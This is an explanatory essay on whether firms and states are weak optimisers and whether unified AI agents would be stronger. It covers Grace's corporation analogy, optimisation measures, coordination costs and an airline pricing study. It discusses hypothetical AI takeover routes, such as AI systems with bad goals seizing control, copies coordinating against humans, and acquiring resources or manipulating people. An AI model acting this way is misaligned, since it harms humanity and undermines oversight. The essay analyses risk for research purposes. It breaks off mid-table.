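# Whether institutions are weak optimisers and unified AI agents would be stronger

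## The question and how it arose

Firms and governments pursue goals that no person could reach alone. A car maker uses the work of a hundred thousand people to turn ore and rubber into vehicles, and a state taxes millions of households to fund an army. Such institutions do a lot of harm in the process, but so far none has wrecked the world. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) find this record reassuring, since people already live alongside powerful systems whose aims differ from their own. Others answer that institutions do limited damage because they are bad at pursuing their aims, and that AI systems may be much better at it.

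"Institution" here means a lasting organisation of people with offices, rules and stated aims, usually a firm or a state.

An *objective* is an outcome that a system works towards, such as a bakery selling every loaf by closing time. A *side effect* results from pursuing an objective but is not included in it. The bakery's van wakes the neighbours at four in the morning, but if the baker considers only how many loaves are sold, the noise does not affect when the van leaves.

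An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps. For example, an agent asked to book a cheap flight to Lisbon searches several sites, compares the fares, fills in the form and pays.

The *principal-agent problem* is the economists' name for the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your aims. A driver takes a squealing car to a garage. The mechanic knows whether the brakes need replacing, the driver does not, and the mechanic earns more if they do. Firms have the same trouble at every level, as when an executive, in an example from Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, passes up a gain for the company out of fear of personal legal liability. (The "agent" in this phrase is a representative. An AI agent is simply a system that acts, though it becomes a representative too once somebody hands it a task.)

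### Corporations as artificial agents

The comparison is older than the current generation of AI. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots was very small. He argued that people overlooked the artificial intelligent agents they already lived alongside, namely corporations, and that society still had to work out the rights and responsibilities of both people and corporations. A forum post titled *The UFAI among us* ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI") treats the same idea as an engineering question. Its author imagines building an AI out of human beings, each doing part of a task, and asks whether it would be any less likely to develop goals that conflict with theirs. The author notes that most readers probably already belong to such a machine, and considers the corporation a poor design because information travels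 well down a hierarchy but badly up it.

How intelligent a corporation is depends on the kind of intelligence at issue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes speed, quality and collective superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* places corporations closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves that term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any existing human group. Corporations are superhuman in the limited sense that they can do things no single employee could, which gives the comparison with superintelligence some merit.

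### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, who researches the likely consequences of advanced AI at AI Impacts, turned the comparison into an objection. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) first sets out the standard three-step argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss.

The argument starts from the claim that superhuman AI systems, which Grace takes to be systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are commercially valuable because a user can give them an objective and leave the planning to them. Training may also produce them unintentionally. And a system whose choices conflict has some reason to revise itself to make them consistent, so a slightly goal-directed system may become more so.

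The next step in the argument is that the AI systems' goals will probably be terrible by human standards. Goals that look compatible can still conflict, because almost any goal gives its holder a use for more resources. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but once energy runs short, each project could deprive the other of the energy it needs. A lethal goal can also be useful for a time. An AI system whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue might serve that company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Even when developers have a good goal in mind, they know of no way to give a powerful system exactly that goal.

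The last step is that systems with bad goals could take control of the future from humans. They might do so quickly, through far better technology and strategy or through repeated self-improvement, or slowly, as their greater intelligence helps them accumulate money and power.

Grace then runs the argument again with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations are goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable. The revenue example hardly needs rewording, as revenue is already a corporate objective. Nobody has a reliable way to give a corporation exactly the goals that people would choose for it. A corporation is also more capable than any individual, so by the last step it ought to gain control over the future at everyone else's expense. A few parts of the argument, such as the reference to machine-learning training, do not apply to corporations, but Grace does not think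 the argument depends on them. The conclusion would be that corporations are on course to destroy nearly everything people value, which hardly anyone believes. Grace grants that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but people do not regard those problems as existential threats.

Philosophers say that an argument like this "proves too much". Its steps, applied to a familiar case, lead to a conclusion that looks false, so either a step is wrong or the argument relies on an unstated condition. Grace lists some conditions that might explain why corporations have not destroyed the world. Corporations consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent. They may also not be smart enough, or not coherent enough. If one of these is the reason, she argues, the case about AI has to mention it as a condition that applies to corporations and not to AI systems.

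Grace is asking for a missing premise, not claiming that AI is safe. She ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she does not see how one would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. If her objection is sound, she expects a future much like the present, with large systems whose roughly known goals overlap with human goals enough that many people are glad the systems exist. These systems seek power and cause trouble, and organised groups of people keep the trouble under control, "for some definition of 'under control'".

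Grace and Young (2024) repeated the point in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, writing that the argument from competent agents with bad goals seems to apply to human groups as well, "so we need an explanation of why those are not an existential risk". They also argued, more hopefully, that people avoid being at the mercy of companies partly by watching which ones deserve trust and making them compete for customers, and might do the same with AI systems.

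### Two replies

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, the AI safety researchers Jenner and Treutlein (2022) offered the kind of explanation Grace had asked for. They wrote that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Corporations outperform individuals at many tasks, but groups of people cannot scale up their abilities as far as AI systems can. One reason is that any corporation employs only a small part of humanity. Another is that, while an extremely well-coordinated corporation might be dangerous, people in real corporations share only some of their values and lose a great deal by coordinating badly.

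Grace considers systems somewhat more capable than the best human, but Jenner and Treutlein expect humanity to keep building stronger ones, so that at some point the systems could overpower everyone. If so, a corporation of today's size is a poor guide to how powerful AI might become. Jenner and Treutlein also think economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but much more slowly than AI is gaining in ability.

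Small head count and poor coordination are different explanations for why corporations might be harmless to humanity as a whole, and it matters a lot which is right. If corporations are harmless because they are small, how well they pursue their objectives hardly matters, because even a perfectly run firm with fifty thousand employees would still face several billion outsiders. A state can call on a much larger share of the human race.

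A short reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, posted on 19 October 2022, the same day as Jenner and Treutlein's, considered governments instead of corporations. Its author argued that the greatest danger should be expected from the most powerful human organisations, just as it would be from the most powerful AI systems, and that the governments of the United States and China are far larger and more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times, which resembles a less severe form of the quick route to disaster in the basic argument. Some governments have also seized enormous power and ruined many people's lives, which resembles the slow route. No government has ever ruled everybody, and governments do not seem to last for ever, but the author thought it plausible, though not probable, that new technology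 and economic change could alter either of these facts.

The reply also weakens the evidence from corporations. Governments would obviously not let a company keep nuclear weapons, and they may hold back any company that threatens to become a rival. To that extent, the mild record of corporations reflects government supervision and shows little about what they would do without it. The author thought it unclear whether the history of governments supports or undermines the argument for AI risk. At a minimum, anyone who reasons from institutions to AI has to consider states as well as firms.

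### The argument in four premises

Extending Jenner and Treutlein's point about coordination into a fuller argument requires two more terms. *Optimisation strength* is how far a system moves outcomes towards ones that rank high on its objective, given its options. A weak optimiser moves them only a little. A *unified AI agent* is an AI system, or a set of copies of one, whose parts all act on the same objective.

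1. Institutions optimise weakly.
2. That weakness limits how severe their side effects become.
3. Unified AI agents would lack the limits that make institutions weak.
4. So the record of institutions gives little assurance about AI.

These limits are the time and effort needed to coordinate many people, factions with conflicting goals, a willingness to settle for good enough, and leaders who soon leave. Premise 4, the conclusion, is modest. It removes a reason for feeling safe but does not show that AI agents will do great harm, which would require separate arguments about their goals and power.

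Premise 2, here called the *severity claim*, is the least obvious of the four. An example from Grace helps show its appeal. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by switching the heating on and off. A smarter one also opens and closes the windows. A far smarter system would upgrade the house, fund research and development, influence the surrounding culture and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. The objective stays the same, but each system rearranges more of the world to achieve it, and everything in the part it rearranges is open to side effects.

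Other explanations of the record compete with the severity claim. A comment in a forum discussion called *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* mentions competing factions and failures to coordinate, but also says that states and corporations have no incentive to get rid of people, because they rely on them, and that other powerful actors keep each institution in check. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Grace's essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, adds that the people inside a corporation can usually stop it from going too far. These last three restraints could restrain even an institution that is good at pursuing its objective. If they explain most of the record, premise 2 is false or at least overstated.

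The conclusion might still hold for a different reason. According to the comment about reliance on people, advanced AI would remove that reliance, and AI systems stronger than all of humanity would not be constrained by a balance of power. But Grace and Young's idea of making AI systems compete for users suggests that an outside restraint on companies might also work on AI.

Arguments for premise 3 usually start from the fact that AI systems can be copied. Commenters on the *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* page argue that employees' incentives often conflict, and conflict more as a firm grows and adds layers of hierarchy. They argue that copies of one AI system could work together far more coherently than any corporation. One adds that copies could pass on what they had learned by sharing their weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, while people have to talk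 and read. Another thinks that large human conspiracies eventually leak and that an AI would have no such difficulty coordinating with itself. These are conjectures by forum readers and are not based on experiments.

Grace gives some theoretical reasons to take seriously the rival to premise 3, that AI agents would be incoherent in much the same ways as institutions. No computer can choose the best action every time, so every real goal-directed system is what she calls a "pseudo-agent". Some may fall far short of that ideal and still be useful. A household robot that ran on a huge set of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", could reliably tidy a home without ever looking for a new way to tidy it. A system with conflicting preferences might also fail to repair them. Grace imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears,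 and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its view of oranges and pears is unstable and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

Buyers might want AI systems that are only weakly goal-directed. People who cannot spell out everything they care about will get unwelcome surprises from a system that pursues the stated goal too hard. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects buyers to choose more goal-directedness than would be good for society, since some of the side effects fall on other people, but she sees no reason to think the level would be very high.

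Jenner and Treutlein doubt that this holds for hard tasks. They agree that an AI system could drive a car without being a dangerous optimiser. But they argue that a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently cannot must, almost by definition, do it in new and strange ways, many of which involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. They expect people to keep setting harder objectives, so AI systems will not be limited to tasks as safe as driving.

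The rival to premise 3 is also less reassuring on its own than it may seem. Incoherent AI agents would be safer than unified ones only if incoherence limits harm, which is the severity claim again. Someone who rejects premise 2 therefore can't take much reassurance from learning that AI agents are as incoherent as institutions.

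## What it means to optimise weakly or strongly

Assessing Premise 1, that institutions optimise weakly, requires a way to measure how strongly a firm or state optimises. The usual measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose essays shaped much of the early debate about AI risk. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed judging a system by how small a target it hits.

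To apply the measure, list the possible outcomes and rank them by how well they serve the system's objective. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, and divide by the total. The negative base-2 logarithm of that share is the system's optimisation strength in bits:

strength = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a bakery could send its van out on 1,000 routes, ranked by how many loaves each would sell. A tenth of the routes are at least as good as the one in 100th place, so that route scores −log₂(0.1), or about 3.3 bits. The best route scores about 10 bits, the 500th scores 1, and the worst scores 0, because every route is at least as good. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that would have done as well. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because these shares are often extremely small. Someone shuffling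 the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

A baker can also score bits by luck. One who picked a route at random would score about 1.4 bits on average, and among a thousand such bakers, roughly one would pick the best route and score 10 bits. A single success is therefore poor evidence that a firm optimises strongly, especially since people mostly study firms that succeeded. When someone knows the odds for each plan, Yudkowsky suggests ranking plans by their expected results, which removes the luck in how a plan turned out.

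### What the measure leaves open

The score depends on which outcomes go on the list. If the bakery's list also includes 9,000 hopeless routes, such as driving round the block all morning, the 100th-best route rises from 3.3 bits to 6.6, though the van's route is unchanged. For real products, the score can vary far more. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) takes the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle, so the Corolla reflects a vast amount of optimisation compared with a random heap of atoms. Among the cars that engineers could build from the same atoms, it is good but not the best, since a few would be faster, safer or cheaper to run. A critic who calls a car maker a weak optimiser and an admirer who calls it a strong one may have different lists in mind.

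Counting also treats every outcome as equally likely to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the system did nothing or took some standard action. A score of two bits then means the default chance was one in four. A commenter on the review objected that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the default, which is basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but one has to know that already to assign the default probabilities. Choosing a default is certainly hard for institutions. If a country grows richer under some government, the government's score depends on how rich the country would have become otherwise, which nobody can observe.

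The choice of objective also matters, because any behaviour scores perfectly on *some* objective. After thirty coin tosses, for example, it is always possible to claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence of heads and tails. Yudkowsky's answer is that we should credit a system with a goal only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is allows a shorter overall description of what happens next. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which develops a different formal measure, avoids the same problem by letting researchers define the objective over states of the world and leave out the system's own actions.

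How strongly a firm seems to optimise depends on which objective we attribute to it. Profit is the obvious choice, but a firm that pays its managers lavishly and its shareholders little looks weak at earning profits for shareholders and strong at enriching managers. The choice also determines what counts as a side effect, since the shareholders' loss is a failure if the objective is profit but a side effect if it is managers' pay. Choosing an objective is harder for states, because a ministry could be judged by its founding statute, its minister's priorities or its officials' wish to keep their jobs. Some institutions may have no consistent ranking of outcomes, like the system with circular preferences in Grace's fruit example, and Yudkowsky does not count going round such a circle as optimisation.

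Finally, a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. So an extra bit may be worth a few pence or a few billion pounds, and a firm's score does not by itself show how much of the world the firm has changed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers two ways to account for the size of these differences and finds problems with both. In one of them, adding a terrible outcome to the list changes the score even if that outcome could never occur.

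Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact scores outside small, formal problems, and treats the measure as an ideal to approximate. For firms and states, it is mostly useful for comparisons that use the same list, default and objective.

### Strength, resources and intelligence

A score in bits measures only results, so a system can score highly either by being clever or by using a lot of resources. Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient and works across many domains. He calls natural selection stupid by human standards, even though it produced butterflies, because human engineers given billions of years and as many experiments would do far better.

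Yudkowsky at first suggested dividing a system's bits by the resources it used. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) Yudkowsky largely agreed. If one mind reaches 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another reaches 80 bits with two trillion, both get the same number of bits per step. Yet a blind search would need about a trillion times as many attempts to hit the 80-bit target as the 40-bit one, so the second mind achieves far more with twice the computing. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. Hanson preferred what economists call a production function, which gives output as a function of the inputs and so shows how much one more unit of each would add.

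An institution can therefore be strong without being especially intelligent. *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes power mainly to the authority and trust that get many people to collaborate. Its example is Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate.

A result that scores many bits also isn't necessarily hard to achieve. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a program that has to print ten million binary digits, all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code are enough. Printing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is much harder, yet it scores fewer bits because far more strings qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who has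 already seen the short solution. Even so, sending out ten million identical forms is not very impressive for an office, although the result is very improbable.

Resources also give a system more options, so "weak" could mean either scoring low or falling short of the best available option. A corner shop that finds the best of its 1,000 possible plans scores 10 bits and could not have done better. A multinational that picks the tenth-best of a million plans scores 16.6 bits, 3.3 short of its best. By this measure the multinational is the stronger optimiser, even though it falls further short of its best plan. Employees and journalists notice that shortfall, but people outside the firm are affected by what it does.

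### Relative and absolute coherence

Coherence raises a similar difficulty. In 2026, researchers in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic published the "Hot Mess" paper, on whether AI models' errors become less consistent as the models grow. A critical post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), led to a discussion of what "coherent" means. One commenter thought Google was probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, even though it is far more capable.

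The commenter suggested separate names for two properties. *Relative coherence* is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could. Ten people in one room can easily keep track of each other's work. In a company the size of Google, two teams may build the same tool without knowing about each other, when a small reorganisation would prevent the duplication. *Absolute coherence* is how much activity a system can direct towards one goal over time, regardless of how much it wastes. Even if they worked together perfectly, ten people could not run a search engine for the whole world.

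A large firm can put a smaller share of its effort towards a common end than a small firm does, and still put in far more effort in total. Suppose ten founders put 90 per cent of their effort towards a common end. Their firm has the equivalent of nine people working on it. If a hundred thousand employees put in only 30 per cent, their firm has the equivalent of thirty thousand.

The same commenter gave a smaller example. A student who crams the theorems in a textbook can then solve its exercises, but does not see how the theorems relate to each other or to anything else. The student has become better at mathematics but, in the relative sense, less coherent.

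Another participant suggested that intelligence can make up for incoherence. A system has limited effort, and it may achieve more of its goals by using its incoherent structure as it is than by making it more coherent first. On this view, a more intelligent but less coherent agent could permanently disempower a less intelligent, more coherent one. The participant offered this as a hypothesis without claiming evidence for it, and added that a system with unbounded goals would have more reason to make itself coherent early, as an investment.

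Most complaints about institutions concern relative coherence, for example that departments duplicate work or that projects undo one another. These complaints are often justified, but they do not establish premise 1, because a state that wastes two-thirds of its army's effort may still have the strongest army in the region.

### Work that divides and work that does not

On Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, Yudkowsky compares corporations with superintelligences. He argues that an organisation's advantage over its individual members depends on whether the task splits into parts that people can work on at the same time. Corporations are superhuman at tasks that do, such as designing airliners, where Boeing can produce a far better design than any single one of its engineers could.

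Other work can't be divided among people. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010, before computers could beat the best players. The company could have its strongest player choose the moves, but the rest of the staff would add little, and it would probably lose to the world champion. Speed doesn't add up across people either. According to AISafety.info, no number of programmers will write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity.

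Arbital's other example is a real chess game from 1999, in which Garry Kasparov, then widely regarded as the world's best player, played a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Arbital takes this as a sign that having more players helps little in chess, and the result is consistent with that.

The details of the game complicate that reading. Three years earlier, Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters. The World Team was much harder to beat, and Kasparov wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. The team had official analysts, an online forum, computer analysis and help from Russian grandmasters. One of the analysts, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, kept a tree of everyone's suggestions and their refutations so that people did not repeat each other's work. From the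 tenth move to the fiftieth, the team voted for her recommended move every time. Kasparov was not entirely alone either, as he sometimes consulted two other players.

A comment on the AISafety.info article points out that many minds working in parallel without communicating can do only so much, and that organising their work adds something, though nobody knows how much. Karpov's opponents chose their moves by something close to a plain vote. Kasparov's had some organisation and did much better, but still did not win. How well a task divides therefore depends partly on the task and partly on how well people have organised themselves to do it. Even Boeing's engineers cannot work entirely separately, since a heavier engine needs a stronger wing.

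### Instrumental efficiency

Arbital also holds that corporations are not *instrumentally efficient*. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient relative to you in a given domain if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. (An agent is *epistemically* efficient if you cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong.) A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player. If it makes a move that looks like a blunder, the player should assume that the move is good for a reason they have missed.

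People don't assume that corporations are efficient. A claim that a company could earn 10 per cent more by doing something differently may well be right. Arbital points out that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years. Large, predictable errors in share prices tend not to last because investors can profit from correcting them, but investors have no comparable way to profit from correcting a company's mistakes, so those mistakes persist. Arbital adds that if companies were efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear plant imaginable just by writing a good enough contract.

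The first commenter on the page objects that the threshold has little bearing on how people use the analogy, because being smarter than humans in *every* way is enough to make a system dangerous but a system well short of that can be dangerous too. A defender of the page replies that efficiency is a compact way to distinguish important superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations.

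The objection seems right about premise 1. To be inefficient, a firm only has to miss one better plan that an outsider can see. A firm that picks the hundredth-best of a billion plans has missed 99 better ones and still scores about 23 bits, so a firm can be inefficient without being a weak optimiser. The share-price example also assumes that the company's objective is its shareholders' wealth, but a chief executive who keeps a losing strategy for years may be doing quite well by some other standard.

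### Which tasks institutions do badly

Arbital's more specific claim, that setting a company's strategy is more like playing Go than designing aircraft, so extra people add little, does support premise 1. Companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executive. They sometimes act as though they wanted to survive, and sometimes as though their managers didn't care enough to compete. Few set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on how projects will turn out, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. These are Yudkowsky's judgements and he doesn't measure them, but it is easy to find companies that ruined themselves through avoidable mistakes.

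Institutions are very strong optimisers in other areas. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on how markets and other slow selection processes constrain faster ones, notes that companies routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables, for example to manage fleets of vehicles or data centres. If each of a million variables were a yes-or-no choice, there would be 2^1,000,000 possible plans, and the best of them would score a million bits. No human could search that many plans by hand. Software does much of the searching, which is possible because the company has given it a numerical objective, such as fuel used or hours of delay.

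So "weak" describes how institutions choose a direction much better than it describes how they pursue it. This doesn't necessarily make them safer, because poor strategy often goes together with strong execution, and a government can start a foolish war but keep its army very well supplied.

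## Coordination costs in large organisations

Supplying an army means getting thousands of people to carry out one plan. This takes time, loses information and weakens the planner's control. These losses are called *coordination costs*. They are worse when people's aims conflict, but they would exist even if everyone wanted exactly the same thing.

### Why firms stop growing

In the 1930s economists usually described an economy as coordinating itself through prices. If one trade pays better than another, workers move to it without anyone giving an order. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) pointed out that this description does not fit the inside of a firm, where a worker changes department because a manager tells him to. He asked why anyone sets up a firm if prices coordinate production so well.

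Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. They also have trouble writing long-term contracts, because they do not know exactly what they will need. An employment contract avoids much of this, since the employee agrees to follow orders within limits and the employer decides the details later.

Coase also asked why one enormous firm does not produce everything. He argued that organising people also costs something, and that as a firm grows, each extra transaction may cost more to organise and the person in charge may make more mistakes about where to use staff and equipment. A firm therefore tends to grow until organising one more transaction costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. A bakery could mill its own flour, grow its own wheat and build its own tractors, but the owner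 would soon be supervising very different kinds of work in places far apart. Coase expected costs and mistakes to rise with distance, the variety of the work and how often prices were likely to change.

The economist Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's ideas, acknowledged that this theory establishes little on its own. In *The Logic of Economic Organization* (1988), he wrote that it began as a tautology, which Coase wryly defined as "a proposition that is clearly right". The limit the theory sets is also only comparative, since the bakery stops growing where somebody else can do the next job more cheaply, which may be long before it becomes unable to do the job itself.

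Something does seem to stop firms from growing, though. Canback's *Limits of Firm Size* quotes the economist George Stigler's remark that if size were a great advantage, smaller companies would soon disappear, which they have not. It also quotes Frank Knight's complaint that economists often mentioned diminishing returns to management but had hardly studied them.

### Williamson's model of control loss

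Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, offered a reason why organising costs rise as a firm grows. A manager can supervise only so many people, so a growing firm has to add levels of management. Orders passed down and information passed up become more distorted with each added level.

Williamson cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett as evidence that messages deteriorate in this way. Bartlett had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. One chain began with a picture of an owl, and after eighteen people had each copied the previous person's drawing, the result was recognisably a cat. Bartlett noted that participants could be quite satisfied with their copies.

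The top manager's attention is also limited. A manager with no attention to spare can take in news from a new branch only by giving up detail about the old ones. Williamson stressed that both effects occur even when subordinates fully share their superiors' aims.

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out his model in full. It has three main variables:

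- *s*, the span of control, is the number of people one manager can supervise effectively.
- *a* is the fraction of a subordinate's work that serves the superior's aims, and lies between 0 and 1.
- *n* is the number of levels, counting the top manager and the production workers.

A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 handovers between top and bottom. If each handover preserves the same fraction, the losses multiply:

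control = a^(n−1)

Suppose each handover preserves 90 per cent of what the superior intends. A firm with seven levels has six handovers, so about 53 per cent (0.9⁶) of what the top manager intends reaches the production workers. If each manager has five subordinates, the firm has 5⁶, or 15,625, production workers, who together do about as much of what the top manager wants as 8,300 perfectly directed workers would.

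To find the best size for a firm, Williamson compared this output with what it costs:

net revenue = (P − r)(as)^(n−1) − w₀sⁿ/(s − b)

Here *P* is the price of a unit of output, *r* is the cost of materials and other non-wage inputs per unit, *w₀* is a production worker's wage, and *b* is the factor by which pay rises at each level. Suppose a perfectly directed worker makes one unit a day, which sells for £120 and uses £20 of materials. Production workers earn £35 a day and pay rises by half at each level, so each production worker costs the firm £50 a day once a share of the managers' pay is included. The firm's profit is highest with seven levels, at about £49,000 a day. It makes about £28,000 a day with six levels and loses about £170,000 with eight, because with eight each production worker brings in less than £48 after materials and still costs £50.

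The result depends heavily on the value of *a*. If each handover preserved 0.95 instead of 0.9, the most profitable firm in this example would have fourteen levels and 1.2 billion production workers, too many to be a practical limit. In the model, firm size has a limit whenever *a* is below 1, but the model cannot show that real firms come near it. Because small changes in *a* have such large effects, the claim that copies of one AI system would lose less at each handover matters a great deal.

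The simple version also depends on assuming that *a* is the same at every level, that errors are never corrected, that the firm can sell any quantity at the same price, and that it has already gained all it can from specialisation. It also fixes the span of control, although real firms can change it. A firm with a hundred workers needs three levels if each manager supervises ten people and four if each supervises five. If each handover keeps 90 per cent, the three-level firm keeps 81 per cent after two handovers. The four-level firm has three handovers, so it does better only if closer supervision raises the share kept at each one above about 93 per cent.

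### Can organisations correct the loss?

In 1980, Marris and Mueller challenged the assumption that errors pile up, arguing that good monitoring could keep them in check. In their model, an organisation can grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, who report this argument, reject it, arguing that no amount of monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original.

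Managers can check information as well as copy it, for example by visiting the factory, counting the stock or asking two people the same question. Suppose an instruction has a 0.9 chance of being passed on correctly at each handover. If the receiver instead hears it from three independent people and goes with the majority, that chance rises to 0.972, and about 84 per cent of instructions survive six handovers instead of 53 per cent. The firm regains some control but has the expense of sending everything three times. The check also fails if all three people misunderstand the instruction in the same way.

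In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), Calvo and Wellisz studied supervision rather than communication. They found that the height of the hierarchy does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when they are being monitored, but may limit it if they can. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that the first finding needs bold additional assumptions and that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981. In any case, unpredictable inspections discourage slacking but do much less to help an honest worker who has misheard an order.

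McAfee and McMillan (1990) concluded in *Organizational diseconomies of scale* that how inefficient a firm becomes depends on the length of its hierarchy, and that the cost of running the hierarchy limits the firm's size.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated one boss and one completely honest, obedient worker. The boss gave orders and asked for information, each message lost a little accuracy, and the boss used the answers to decide what to order and ask next. In eight of ten runs, each a hundred decisions long, control suddenly collapsed and never recovered. Control also collapsed in the other two runs when the researchers extended them.

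In the simulation, a boss with a poor picture of the business asks poor questions and so gets an even poorer picture. But an earlier version, in which the worker's answers worsened only in proportion to the boss's questions, produced no collapse. The researchers thought this unrealistic and changed the equation so that worse questions led to disproportionately worse answers. They acknowledge that the model proves nothing. Its prediction that every organisation will eventually fail is also hard to test, because it doesn't specify when.

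Organisations without bosses still have this problem. In the same paper's example of a law partnership, nobody gives orders, but the partners still need to know who has which expertise and who has time to help. Ten partners form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so in a large partnership it is hard to find out whom to ask. The partners will probably appoint someone to collect and pass on this information, and their messages will then pass through a chain again.

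### How an airline sets its fares

The theory does not determine how much a real firm loses. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021) had unusually good data for studying this question in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*. A large, unnamed US airline gave them two years of data covering nearly 300,000 flights and 470 domestic routes. The paper's 2023 revision describes the sales, the searches on the airline's website, each department's decisions and the code that allocates seats to fares.

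The airline divides the work between three departments. Network planning decides where to fly and how many seats to provide. The pricing department sets the possible fares for each route. Revenue management forecasts demand. A program then uses the fares, the forecast and the number of seats left to calculate how many seats to offer at each fare. The researchers found nothing in the airline's performance measures to suggest that the departments had conflicting incentives, which makes the study a good test of coordination among people with the same aim.

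The program uses a shortcut based on a rule from the 1970s. Suppose a seat costs $100 now, but a business traveller might pay $400 for it later. Under the rule, the airline holds the seat back if the chance of selling it for $400 is above a quarter, because a quarter of $400 is $100. The program treats all later demand as if it arrived at once. It prices every flight separately, even though passengers compare flights, and it ignores competitors' fares.

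The departments failed to reconcile the fare menu with the demand forecasts. In 98 per cent of observations, by revenue management's own estimates, raising the lowest fare on the menu would have brought in more money even after some passengers dropped out. A program that chose the most profitable fare would never have offered these fares, but the airline's program defaults to the lowest fare when a flight has plenty of empty seats.

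Revenue management knew about the problem but could not change the menu, so its analysts exaggerated their forecasts. A higher forecast makes a held-back seat seem more likely to sell, so the program releases fewer cheap seats. On average the forecasts exceeded actual demand by 15 per cent, and by nearly 25 per cent about three months before departure. This workaround cut the share of flights whose fares were too low, by the department's own estimates, from a possible 98 per cent to 38 per cent. Walsh (2023), in *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*, quotes Natan's explanation that each department chose the best inputs it could when they were "unable to coordinate".

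### What better coordination would change

Hortaçsu and colleagues estimated how passengers choose between flights on 39 routes where one airline had no nonstop competitor, and simulated what would happen if that airline set fares differently.

In the first simulation, the pricing department removed every fare that clashed with revenue management's estimates. Revenue fell by 5 per cent, and leisure travellers' surplus, the value they get from their tickets beyond what they pay, fell by 40 per cent. The airline earned more when the pricing department ignored the estimates, because they were wrong. They were wrong partly because they treated each flight as if passengers had no other flight to choose.

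In the second, revenue management changed how much it exaggerated and the fare menus stayed the same. Less exaggeration reduced revenue. Exaggerating 50 per cent more would have raised revenue by less than 1 per cent, and the airline discouraged very large forecast errors anyway. Neither department could therefore gain much by changing alone.

The third simulation replaced the whole arrangement with a single decision-maker who had accurate estimates of demand, considered all of a route's flights together and planned for later price changes. The results, compared with the airline's actual practice, were mixed:

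| Outcome | Change under a single decision-maker |
|---|---|
| Airline revenue | +14% |
| Leisure travellers' surplus | +8% |
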